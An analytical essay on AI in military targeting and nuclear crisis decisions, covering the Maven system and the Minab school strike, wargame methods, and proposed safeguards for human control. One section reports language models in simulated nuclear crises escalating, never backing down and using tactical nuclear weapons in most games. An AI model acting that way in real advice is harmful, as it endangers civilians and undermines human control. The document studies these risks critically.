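The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces used AI to help choose targets on a scale that researchers could previously only imagine. They used the Maven Smart System, which runs on Palantir software, to combine intelligence and help officers identify targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. The Washington Post credited AI with part of the first day's pace, according to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026). In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI tools were helping leaders decide faster than the enemy could react.

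A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, though each may have received more time, because many people can work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before. But Maven also reduces the number of people involved. Kahn and colleagues note that before the war, one American corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. Little was lost if most of those 2,000 only moved information around, but if some of them used to notice when a target looked wrong, the corps lost a check that no rule about human approval would replace.

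On the first day, a strike on a girls' elementary school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. US officials have told reporters that American forces were involved. Pentagon investigators blamed flawed intelligence, old images and too much reliance on AI, according to Russian and Chinese summaries of a Bloomberg report (Калинин, *Провал разведки и технологий*, 2026; 凤凰网, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭*, 2026).

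The reported details suggest an error of omission. Years earlier, analysts had listed the site as a military facility. By 2018, commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An American analyst noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir told reporters that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

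If this account is right, those officers took the absence of a warning as a sign that someone or something had checked. Their mistake would differ from that of a cadet who changes a right answer because an algorithm disagrees. Neither the aircraft task nor the drone task could have measured the officers' mistake. To study it, researchers would have to give participants a list of targets with some outdated entries, tell half of the participants that software had processed the list, and count how many entries each group questioned.

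The published accounts do not establish whether Maven recommended the school or only displayed an old entry, who approved the strike, or how long that person looked at it. They also do not give the number of proposed targets that officers rejected during the campaign, or compare Maven's mistakes with those of the older, slower process. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets, but he was describing such systems from outside. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control.

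Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, thinks the choice between a human and a machine matters less than whether anyone checks the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody questioned, and AI can repeat such mistakes faster. The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab is such a check, but it had not released its findings by late November 2026.

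## How well do simulations predict what leaders would do?

No two states have ever fought a nuclear war, so nobody can check a nuclear wargame against a real one, as the Pentagon can compare the strike on Minab with the orders and images behind it. Researchers have to ask instead how closely the game resembles the real decision. Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022), in *Wargaming for International Relations research*, call this ecological validity, meaning how far people behave in a test as they would in life. They expect wargames to have more of it than surveys because the scenario absorbs the players, experienced players resemble real officials, and players decide in groups and live with the consequences of their choices.

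Neither of the two main games has the last of these advantages, because in both the International Crisis Wargame and the Hoover Institution's Taiwan game, the second half starts from the same point whatever the players did in the first. Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, also objects that beating surveys is a low bar. A game can be more realistic than a questionnaire and still provide little evidence of what a leader would do when the decision could destroy cities.

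How much realism a game needs depends on the prediction. Players only have to respond in the same direction as leaders for a game to forecast that a certain fact makes leaders more cautious, but they would have to behave almost exactly like leaders for it to forecast that 9 percent of cabinets would use nuclear weapons in a given crisis. Lin-Greenberg and colleagues advise using games to explain decisions, not to predict them. Tecott replies that anyone who understands what causes a decision can predict it a little better, at least as a probability. Tecott is right, but only for forecasts of the direction in which a fact moves leaders.

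### Nobody dies in a wargame

Players who order a nuclear strike in a simulation don't face its consequences, but there is some evidence that they take the games seriously anyway. Schneider and colleagues compared an online session of their wargame with a survey that used the same scenario. Among the players, 97.5 percent correctly answered questions that checked whether they had understood the scenario, compared with 73 percent of the survey's respondents. One player who pushed for nuclear use wrote that the team had overruled and impeached its head of government. The players were clearly paying attention, but these results don't show that they felt afraid.

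It is also hard to know which way the players' lack of real fear distorts the results. League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, think that games give players an unrealistic bias towards action (*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*). But real danger could make a leader rasher than any player, and in Hüholt and Szech's experiment on donations, people were more willing to hand a decision to an AI when the decision was real.

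Researchers could still trust the differences between groups if low stakes affected every team equally, but that is doubtful when a treatment works through fear. The International Crisis Wargame tested whether leaders who might lose control of their weapons would panic and strike first, but its players faced no real danger. This may partly explain why vulnerable teams held back. The finding that teams with a way to hack the enemy took more risks has a similar weakness, because those risks had no real consequences for the players.

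Tecott suggests using virtual reality to make games feel more real, as the Nuclear Biscuit does with its siren and countdown. Researchers could run the same crisis with and without the siren. If stress changed the players' choices, the researchers would at least know the direction of the error in calmer games.

### Who plays the leaders?

Few players have held high office, but Schneider told The Record, in *Wargames director Jackie Schneider on why cyber is one of 'the most interesting scholarly puzzles'*, that former foreign ministers and heads of state had taken part in some of her games. She also said that experts on cyber operations and experts on nuclear weapons play crises "very similarly", with differences in the details. Cyber specialists, for instance, thought of calling up reserves to help defend networks at home.

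That comparison is between two kinds of expert. To learn whether leaders and the public decide alike, researchers have to give both the same problem, and two studies of machines come close to this. In Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments, members of Parliament and the British public reacted differently to an automated nuclear threat. In Kahn and colleagues' study, West Point cadets gave in to an adviser much less often than young members of the public did. Both results suggest caution in using ordinary volunteers to predict how officials will treat a machine, even if the two groups handle the rest of a crisis similarly.

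Even if real ministers played these games, the results would describe what teams do on average, while in a crisis one particular leader decides. If nine cabinets in ten would refuse to automate a nuclear launch, the danger would come from the tenth, and knowing the average would not help identify its leader.

The players are also mostly American. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge a bias towards the American perspective in the Taiwan game. In Schneider and colleagues' International Crisis Wargame, 71 percent of the players were American and the rest came from more than 30 countries. But most of the players in Norway and Argentina were naval officers, so a difference between those sessions and the American ones could come from their profession instead of their nationality. The session in Thailand is unusually interesting because it followed unofficial talks between Indian and Pakistani experts,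 but it stopped before the scenario in which the enemy invades.

The list of players' nationalities includes no Russians, Chinese or North Koreans. This matters because much of the argument about automated retaliation concerns Russia and North Korea, and culture seemed to affect how players understood the crisis. The American players especially took a great interest in a port that the booklets barely mentioned, because they struggled to see why a state would fight over a semi-autonomous region with no strategic value. Players from a country that had lost a province might have understood the dispute without looking for a strategic motive.

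Asking Americans to play the other side doesn't solve this. Jaffer and Jones warn of mirror-imaging, in which players assume that an opponent thinks as they do.

### Do the forms and briefings suggest the answers?

The Taiwan form lists the AI weapon's settings, so no team could overlook the weapon. Every team saw the same form, which keeps comparisons between groups fair, but a different form might have changed how many teams chose each setting. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) recommends that designers offer a variety of actions, including some that would count against the researchers' hypothesis. The Taiwan form meets this standard reasonably well, since teams could also leave every decision to humans or hold fire no matter what.

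The president's list of priorities, which puts avoiding escalation last, may be a bigger problem. Lamparth and colleagues tested its effect, though only on language models, and found that it can push them towards force. When they included the list, GPT-3.5 chose automatic fire about 14 percentage points more often and firing at nearby Chinese vessels about 17 points more often. It chose full human control about 16 points less often. GPT-4 did not choose the AI weapon more often, but it became less likely to hold fire.

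Recruitment can also prime players. Schneider and colleagues advertised their game as a general crisis exercise so that people would not arrive expecting to use cyberattacks. But some advertisements mentioned new technology and may have attracted people who were keen on it.

### Scripts, referees and worst cases

Neither of the main games normally has a live opponent. Schneider and colleagues were less worried about this once they saw the players' plans, because players often wrote what they would do if the enemy made a certain move, and some saved their cyberattack for later. These players were imagining an opponent, but a real one might have made moves they didn't expect.

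In SIGNAL, a game built by Letchford and colleagues, three people play against each other as leaders of imaginary countries. They can trade, form alliances, bargain over weapons and attack each other, and the organisers vary which weapons they have. Thousands of people have played it on a board or online. Goldblum and Reddie (2023) report in *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming* that the game gave some support to the theory that low-yield nuclear weapons make nuclear use more likely. But the designers kept the game simple to isolate causes. It lacks the battlefield realism of a military game and the professional policymakers who often play in seminars.

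A game with a live opponent also needs rules or a referee to decide who wins each clash. SIGNAL gives every action fixed costs and effects. Many traditional games use referees, and Goldblum and Reddie warn that referees could steer a game towards the result its sponsor wants. Tecott adds that referees work in a hurry and may push players towards a lesson they want to teach. A scripted game avoids this bias because the referee can't favour anyone.

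The treatments can be extreme. Schneider and colleagues chose a worst-case hack so that, if it didn't make people strike first, they could conclude that weaker hacks wouldn't either. Some teams did loosen central control when they faced a devastating hack, but that doesn't show they would do so for a flaw that might delay a few orders.

The argument for using a worst case is also incomplete, because a milder vulnerability arguably gives players more reason to strike first. Some players held back because they thought their weapons would not fire. With a milder vulnerability, their weapons would still work but might soon stop working. Researchers could test this by giving different teams a severe, moderate or slight vulnerability.

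### What does "no effect" mean with 48 teams?

Lamparth and colleagues report that the weapon's accuracy had no effect on what people chose. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of teams. Suppose that 24 of the 48 teams read about the less accurate weapon and 24 about the more accurate one, and that about half of all teams choose automatic fire. Even if accuracy makes no difference, the two groups will seldom choose automatic fire equally often, just as two people who each toss a coin 24 times will seldom get the same number of heads.

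By convention, researchers call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. With groups of 24, the difference has to be about 28 percentage points, or seven teams. A real effect of exactly that size would still fall short about half the time through bad luck. For an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect, which is the usual target, the true difference must be about

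(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 24) = 2.8 × 0.144 = 0.40

or 40 percentage points. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent rule and the 0.84 from the 80 percent target. The square root is the typical size of the gap that chance creates between the groups. If automatic fire were rare, the game could detect a somewhat smaller effect, but the share would still have to rise from 5 percent to more than a third.

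| True share choosing automatic fire | Chance that 48 teams reveal the difference | Teams needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% | About 80% | About 48 |
| 40% and 60% | About 28% | About 200 |
| 45% and 55% | About 11% | About 800 |

An effect of 20 percentage points would matter a great deal to a navy, but a game with as few teams as the Taiwan game would fail to detect it about seven times in ten. Detecting it reliably would take about 200 teams, or 900 players at that game's average team size. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many.

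Suppose that exactly 12 of the 24 teams in each group had chosen automatic fire. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, would still run from 28 percentage points in one direction to 28 in the other. A finding of "no effect" here means that accuracy probably didn't have a very large effect on the players' choices, though they may still have taken it into account.

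The 214 players do not help as much as their number suggests, because their teams produced only 48 decisions.

Small samples can also exaggerate effects, because a small study can detect a modest effect only when chance makes it look large. In the Taiwan game, China's response changed what teams did next. That effect is probably real, but it might well be smaller if the game were repeated.

The same caution applies to the most reassuring result in the International Crisis Wargame, which is that no team with a vulnerability but no exploit used nuclear weapons. The published percentages suggest that about 20 such teams played the second scenario. Even if one in seven teams in that position would use nuclear weapons, a sample of 20 would include no nuclear use about 5 percent of the time. The game is good evidence that fear of a hack doesn't usually lead to a first strike, but it can't rule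 out that such fear sometimes would.

### Did players trust a machine more with nuclear weapons?

The results of the two main games seem to conflict. Some teams in the International Crisis Wargame planned for nuclear retaliation without the leadership, possibly by machine. In Keating's session of the Taiwan game, every group kept a human in the loop for a system that defended ships. It would be strange if people trusted a machine with nuclear retaliation but not with defending ships.

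| | International Crisis Wargame | Keating's session of the Taiwan game |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 2018 to 2020 | Autumn 2025 |
| Purpose of the force | Nuclear retaliation, in most of the plans | Defence of ships, possibly by firing first |
| Main worry | Losing the ability to give orders | Reacting too slowly |
| Source of the idea | The players | The briefing |
| Who or what would act | Officers, a machine, or unclear | An AI system |
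| Known result | At least 4 of 59 vulnerable teams loosened control or threatened to | Every group kept a human in the loop |

The two results may differ only by chance, with participants in both holding the same attitudes. Suppose that one team in 15 is willing to automate, close to the minimum rate among the vulnerable nuclear teams, and that Keating's session had five groups. The chance that all five would refuse is (14/15)⁵, or about 71 percent. Even if 30 percent of teams were willing, the chance would be about 17 percent.

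If the difference is real, players may be more willing to automate a response to an attack than a decision to fire first. Retaliation requires less judgment than a first strike, and the machine's owner has already been attacked. But two of the four plans that Schneider and colleagues quote don't fit this explanation. One team's officers would have launched after a successful cyberattack, and another team's forces would have launched after a lost war, so either team could have been the first to use nuclear weapons. The Taiwan game offers a better test, because a team could select both automatic fire and "hold fire unless fired upon". If players accept automation because it is limited to retaliation, most of the teams that chose automatic fire should have added that restriction. Lamparth and colleagues have published their data, so someone could check this.

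Another possibility is that the nuclear teams feared decapitation, an attack that kills their leaders or cuts them off. A cabinet that cannot send orders can no longer make the decision, while refusing to let a carrier group fire automatically only slows the response somewhat. All four plans came from teams whose command system was vulnerable, which fits this explanation. However, the researchers did not publish how many teams with secure systems wrote similar plans.

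The nuclear teams' imaginary devices were even less proven than the ships' AI, so newness alone may not explain why players distrusted the AI. The difference may be that the Taiwan briefing gave an accuracy figure, which reminded players that the AI makes mistakes, while a team that wrote "dead hand" on a form never had to consider that the device could raise false alarms.

Finally, the Taiwan game's menu listed automation as an option for every team, while the nuclear game gave teams a blank box, so it recorded automation only when a team thought of it. Researchers could measure how much this matters by giving half the teams in the same game a menu and the other half a blank box.

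Fear of losing command is the most plausible explanation, because it is the only one that explains why leaders would accept a machine they otherwise distrust. But the two games differ in at least five ways, and they took place more than five years apart. In that time, chatbots became widely used and the American government publicly promised to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear use. We would learn far more from a game that varied these factors separately than from comparing these two.

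### Can language models play the leaders?

The Hoover researchers took more than a year to collect 48 teams. A language model can play hundreds of games in hours, which would solve the sample size problem if its decisions matched people's.

Researchers have tried replacing people with computers in wargames before. Lamparth and colleagues cite a history of early American military wargames, in which computer models played more "rationally" than people and used nuclear weapons more often. Schneider told The Record that these programs played to win, and that firing nuclear weapons early was a way to do so.

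Lamparth and colleagues tested 2023 and 2024 versions of three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now several generations old. For each game, one model received the briefing and descriptions of six imaginary players, based on the backgrounds of the first 107 human players. The model wrote a discussion of about 1,050 words for each half of the game and then filled in the form. The researchers ran 80 games for each version of the set-up.

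The models' answers looked broadly similar to people's. Out of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly from people on 16, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. But with 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, the comparison would often miss differences of less than about 25 points, so the models and people could have differed substantially even where the difference was not significant.

The models were less reliable on the question of delegation. All three were more likely than people to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than people to let the AI weapon pick targets while a human decided whether to fire. GPT-3.5 chose fully automatic fire about 18 percentage points more often than GPT-4o. Using GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4o as a substitute for people would therefore have made leaders appear much more willing to delegate.

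Longer simulated discussions made the models choose more actions and made them less likely to hold fire at all costs or to leave the AI weapon unused. Each character usually spoke once and agreed with the others, even when the researchers asked for more disagreement. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". One of the main reasons to run a wargame instead of a survey is to capture the arguments a real cabinet would have, which these discussions lacked.

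In the most damaging test, the researchers described every member of a team as a strict pacifist, and then as an aggressive sociopath. Neither description significantly changed any of the three models' choices in either half of the game. With 80 games of each kind, the test could have missed differences of less than about 20 points, but six pacifists and six sociopaths should differ by far more than that. Models that can't represent such people can't be used to predict how a fearful, trusting or reckless leader would treat a machine.

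Newer models may do better, and they behave in new ways. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from the stated intention. No model ever gave in or withdrew. Panda and Reddie (2026) report in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that 95 percent of the games included tactical nuclear use.

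Comparing that figure with the 9 percent of human teams that used nuclear weapons in the International Crisis Wargame can't settle whether the models were as restrained as people. Those teams made one decision each in that scenario, while Payne's games had two sides and lasted about 16 turns on average. If each side had a 9 percent chance of using nuclear weapons on every turn, at least one would do so in about 95 percent of games. This calculation is only illustrative, because real turns are not independent and the crises were different.

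Payne's models also responded to deadlines in opposite ways. GPT-5.2's win rate rose from zero in games without a deadline to 75 percent in games with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 100 percent to a third. At most one of these patterns could resemble how people change when time runs out, and the games don't show which. Payne thinks such simulations are useful for strategy only if researchers calibrate them against what they know of human reasoning.

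League and Dawson got much calmer results from AI players at first. Two nuclear powers with an old border dispute avoided war, although they carried out nuclear demonstrations. When the organisers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, both sides still found a way out of the crisis. The players used nuclear weapons only when the organisers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Unlike Payne's games, theirs also let players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list, so League and Dawson can't say which feature made the difference.

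Jaffer and Jones found GPT-4 more cautious than their human team, while Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than people. The direction of the error therefore seems to depend on the model and the set-up, so a researcher can't correct the results by subtracting a known bias.

Running a model more often doesn't remove its bias. A thousand games show precisely what that model does, but every game contains the same bias. League and Dawson also noticed that in their Napoleonic games, France always invaded Russia in 1812, whatever had happened earlier in the game. A model that repeats past events is especially unhelpful for studying a weapon that has no record of use.

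Panda and Reddie conclude that games played only by models provide data about models. They suspect that models escalate partly because they learned from a literature with many threats and few ways to back down. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* agrees that abstract contests between models are weak evidence about real escalation. League and Dawson accept this but still want to study models, because future leaders may decide with an AI's help. That is a good reason to learn what models recommend, but it doesn't show that the leaders they advise would make the same choices.

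Models could still help with the human games. Panda and Reddie suggest using them to write background material and search players' notes for patterns. A model could mark every plan from the International Crisis Wargame that mentions predelegation or automation, and people could check its work. This might be a quick way to produce the missing count, since Schneider and colleagues have put their replication files in a public archive.

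### Which designs would give stronger evidence?

More human players would help most. Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues (2018), in *Next-generation wargames*, proposed using online games to collect large, reproducible sets of human decisions. Letchford and colleagues list the requirements: random assignment, a game that others can repeat, one change at a time, automatic records of what players do, and organisers who don't hint at the answer they expect. An online game can meet these conditions cheaply, but it is unlikely to attract many generals. Researchers could run the same scenario with a thousand volunteers and a few dozen officials, then check whether the volunteers respond in the same direction as the officials.

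A game designed to study delegation should let every team choose whether to delegate to officers, a machine or nobody. Half the teams could have secure communications and half could expect to lose them. Within each half, some teams would decide about retaliation and others about firing first. This would test the two best explanations for the difference between the main games, and show whether fear of losing contact matters more for one kind of decision than for the other. With 50 teams in each of the four groups, researchers would have a good chance of detecting an overall effect of 20 points from either factor. Detecting a 20-point difference between the effect of expected communications loss on retaliation and its effect on firing first would take about four times as many teams.

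Researchers could use fewer players by asking each team to decide twice, once with each version of the weapon. Comparing each team's two decisions would remove much of the noise that arises because some players are bolder than others. But players may guess what the researchers are testing. To see how much this matters, researchers could vary the order of the two versions and also compare only the teams' first answers.

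None of these designs would show directly whether players behave like leaders. For that, researchers need to compare players' choices with real decisions. They could disguise a past crisis and see whether players choose what the officials chose, although experts might recognise it. They could also study less dramatic but more frequent decisions. Warships and air-defence batteries already have automatic settings, and officers choose between them on deployment. A researcher could describe some of those situations to other officers, ask which setting they would use and compare their answers with the logs. Armed forces would have to open the records, at least to researchers with security clearance.

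## Which safeguards for human control does the evidence support?

No study has compared leaders who had a safeguard with leaders who had none, so the case for each safeguard depends on whether it reduces a pressure to delegate that the games and experiments identified. A rule that a human must decide reduces none of these pressures. Leaders who fear losing contact with their forces, or responding too slowly, still have the same reasons to get around it.

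### Networks that can lose a link

A government that expects to keep contact with its forces has less need to delegate to either a commander or a machine. The imaginary leader who compared the two thought central control had a 50 percent chance of failing in an attack. Suppose better communications cut that to 5 percent. The leader should then choose the machine only if its chance of a wrongful launch exceeds the commander's by less than 1 in 40,000, down from 1 in 4,000. Standing orders for the commander also become harder to justify, because they are better than authorising nobody only if the commander's chance of launching wrongly is below 7 in 100,000, down from 7 in 10,000.

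As Jacquelyn Schneider explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, governments accept fragile nuclear networks because having few command posts is efficient and limits who can give orders. A network with more posts and several routes between them would be harder to disable. A network that is resilient, efficient and tightly controlled is possible, but it will be complex and often expensive.

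To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose each communication link to a missile crew has a 20 percent chance of failing in an attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance of delivering a forged order that looks genuine.

| Arrangement | Chance that a real order fails to arrive | Chance that the crew accepts a forged order |
|---|---|---|
| One link | 20% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three links, any one is enough | 0.8% | 3 in 1,000 |
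| Three links, two must agree | 10% | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| Five links, two must agree | 0.7% | 1 in 100,000 |

Letting any one of three links carry an order makes the network more resilient but easier to deceive. Requiring two matching orders makes forgery much harder, but the crew has to wait for the second message. Five links are both more resilient and harder to deceive than one, but the government has to pay for all five. These figures assume that the links fail independently. If they all ran the same software, one hack could disable them all.

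Governments also choose whether their nuclear forces share sensors and links with conventional forces. Schneider expects different dangers from each combination:

| | A few large posts, few routes | Many small posts, many routes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Highest risk of inadvertent nuclear use | Highest risk of accidental nuclear use |
| **Separate** | Highest risk of a deliberate nuclear attack | Most resistant to cyberattack, but least efficient and most expensive |

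Inadvertent use arises from a conventional war, for example when one side bombs a shared command post and the other thinks a nuclear strike has begun. Accidental use happens without anyone deciding to use nuclear weapons.

Schneider's safest recommendation is to duplicate the posts that process warnings and issue orders. A cheaper recommendation is to defend the existing posts better against hackers, but a government would find it hard to prove that this had worked. Proof matters because leaders delegate decisions to machines out of fear. Although they can test a spare radio link, they can never be sure that no hacker is inside the main one.

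The International Crisis Wargame offers some support for securing nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) networks, since the published plans to loosen central control all came from teams whose own networks were vulnerable. The game also suggests that a secure network would make the enemy more cautious, because only teams that could hack the other side's NC3 used nuclear weapons. But a government that secured its own network and kept a way into its rival's would be in the same position as the teams that used nuclear weapons most often.

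Adding more routes doesn't help if they all carry the same false data. Schneider thinks attacks on data are more likely and more dangerous than attacks that shut down a command post, because operators may stop trusting anything the system shows them. She therefore wants governments to also keep manual ways of working.

Survivable forces reduce the same fear. If submarines can retaliate days after an attack, a leader has less reason to give anyone authority in advance. But submarines are expensive, need a way to receive orders, and may not stay hidden forever. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 60 specialists, warns that AI could help an attacker find hidden weapons. The weapons' owner might then feel pressure to use them before losing them.

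Leaders who distrust their officers can vet them. The United States does this through its Personnel Reliability Program, which has had lapses. In a paper for the same meeting, Ankit Panda proposes extending the program to cover the use of AI in nuclear command. There is no direct evidence that vetting makes leaders less willing to automate.

### Does five seconds leave time for judgement?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that Congress guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if a mission required it, but Congress would have to be told. Defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt. The rule would make human approval the norm, and anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify doing so.

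Five seconds is probably enough to recognise an obvious mistake but not to weigh a difficult decision. ARI reports that people need about three seconds to form a minimal picture of a situation, and that more time helps considerably up to about seven seconds. But it also argues that the difference between manual and automatic fire becomes meaningless at ten seconds or less, which would make five seconds too short. Its example is the Patriot crew that had less than ten seconds to respond and shot down a British Tornado in 2003. ARI calls five seconds a bare minimum and says that operators also need training, clear displays and commanders who expect them to question the machine.

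The evidence for the three- and seven-second figures is also indirect. ARI cites a laboratory study of automated driving and a Canadian military report on telling friend from foe. A driver who takes back control has to notice where the other cars are, which is easier than deciding whether to kill someone. In the face-matching experiment, looking at the faces for ten seconds instead of two made people's first answers only slightly more accurate.

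Preparation probably matters more than a few extra seconds. An officer who knows that friendly aircraft are due back can stop a shot in five seconds, but one who has to find out whether any are in the area probably can't.

A minimum review window also does not correct mistakes that people made earlier. Even a reviewer with a full minute for each target in Iran could not have saved the school in Minab by looking only at its outdated entry.

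The exemption for defence is necessary but could easily become too wide. An officer who had to spend five seconds on each of eight incoming missiles would still be deciding when the missiles hit. The weapon in the Taiwan game is also defensive, but its crew has minutes to assess a boat. Congress could base the exemption on how fast the target is approaching, instead of on whether the weapon is called defensive.

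Governments can gain far more than five seconds for nuclear decisions by giving up launch under attack, but they risk losing the missiles in their silos. One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting argued that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomacy between people moves slowly and gives both sides a chance to hold back. Nobody has tested whether more time would make players in the Nuclear Biscuit less likely to launch.

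### Making the check independent

If officers tend to approve whatever the machine recommends, giving them more time won't help much. Training might help, although the West Point study can't show that training was the reason the cadets were harder to mislead.

The second Patriot accident in 2003 shows that training has to cover what the system does automatically. After the first accident, the Army kept the launchers on standby so that nobody could fire without a deliberate extra step. According to ARI, an officer then ordered the launchers to be made ready, meaning only to prepare them, and the system fired automatically. The officer either did not know that it would or forgot under stress. Better training might have prevented this, but a separate control for firing would have been safer because it would not have relied on the officer's memory.

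Another safeguard is to tell officers how reliable a system is in different places. ARI wants suppliers to provide this information before they win a contract, including the system's test conditions, its known failures and the tasks it should not be used for. Test conditions matter because accuracy can fall sharply in a new place. Maven was trained mainly on images of the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it worked poorly in Ukraine until its developers added images from there. An accuracy figure of 95 percent from one war could therefore mislead officers in another.

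The experiments only partly support this safeguard. The cadets trusted a worthless label, so false assurance could make things worse. In the Taiwan game, the weapon's accuracy made no clear difference to players. Reporting a system's accuracy honestly may help an operator decide when to follow its advice, but it may not make a government more careful about delegating.

The best-supported check is to have people reach their own answer before they see the machine's. In the alien-medicine experiments, people under time pressure followed imperfect advice less often when they had to answer first. For targeting, an analyst could examine recent images of a site without knowing why the machine had selected it. If each check took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 analysts, far fewer than the 2,000 people who once staffed a targeting cell.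 Harder cases would take longer, and the analysts would sometimes reject good targets.

An independent check can still fail if nobody hears the result, as happened when an analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed. Armed forces could test their checks by planting known mistakes among the proposed targets and counting how many the reviewers catch. This would fit the Federation of American Scientists' recommendation to test people and AI together instead of only the software. The federation also warns against function creep, in which a tool introduced for a harmless task gradually comes to be used for a dangerous one. It wants a new review, new tests and a new authorisation before any such change.

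### What have governments promised?

The Pentagon made the broadest American promise in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which was to keep a human in the loop for actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President". This covers some of the work before and after the president's choice. Britain and France adopted versions of the promise later that year.

The American and Chinese statement of November 2024 is much narrower. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not mention the systems that warn of an attack, recommend a response or carry out the order. "I wouldn't call it an agreement," Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told Jordan Schneider. Vaddi still considers it a success that both governments included the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. In 2026,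 people outside government were still discussing how to put it into practice.

The statement also does not specify what counts as human control. A leader who switched on a dead hand could argue that a human had made the decision. Vaddi describes a president approving a general plan of attack, which autonomous weapons then carry out without approval for each strike. Chris McGuire, the former State Department official, is confident only that a human must make the first decision to use nuclear weapons. After that, he expects leaders to delegate and thinks AI might make many of the decisions.

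The US defence authorisation act for 2025 declares it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The main rule for other weapons is a Pentagon directive, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That can mean approving each shot or only deciding when to switch the weapon on. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without Congress's approval.

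Promises about software are hard to verify. Governments are unlikely to show rivals their code, and could change it the day after an inspection. Vaddi notes that armed forces closely guard information about how they use AI. Even limits on weapons that inspectors can count have weakened, because New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, has expired.

A pledge also does not remove the reasons to delegate. It might hold if both leaders mainly fear accidents, but probably not if either thinks speed decides wars or hopes to frighten the other by giving up control.

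The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting doubted that governments could build an AI equivalent of the whole nuclear non-proliferation system. The federation suggests starting with smaller steps, such as agreeing on terms, sharing testing methods and reporting incidents. These steps could make each side less likely to misread the other's machines, though they would not prove that anyone was keeping a promise. They would probably work best between governments that already felt secure enough to keep humans in control.

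### Can a supplier set the limit?

A company can also refuse to let a government use its AI for certain purposes. Anthropic's contracts with the Pentagon banned the use of its AI model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes a court's opinion. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept.

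Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that even fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence, but that the most advanced AI systems were not yet reliable enough to power them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making these systems more reliable.

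The Pentagon insisted on contracting only with companies that allowed any lawful use of their AI. In March it declared Claude a supply chain risk. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that the Pentagon usually gives this label to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The Pentagon also ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. According to CNAS, the department believes it needs the most capable AI, without guardrails, to stay ahead of its competitors.

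The courts have disagreed about the Pentagon's response. Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* that a federal judge in California ruled against the government in August, calling its actions "unlawful retaliation". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) explains that the majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge argued that a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions was not a supply chain risk under the law. The California ruling remained in effect.

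Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant it.

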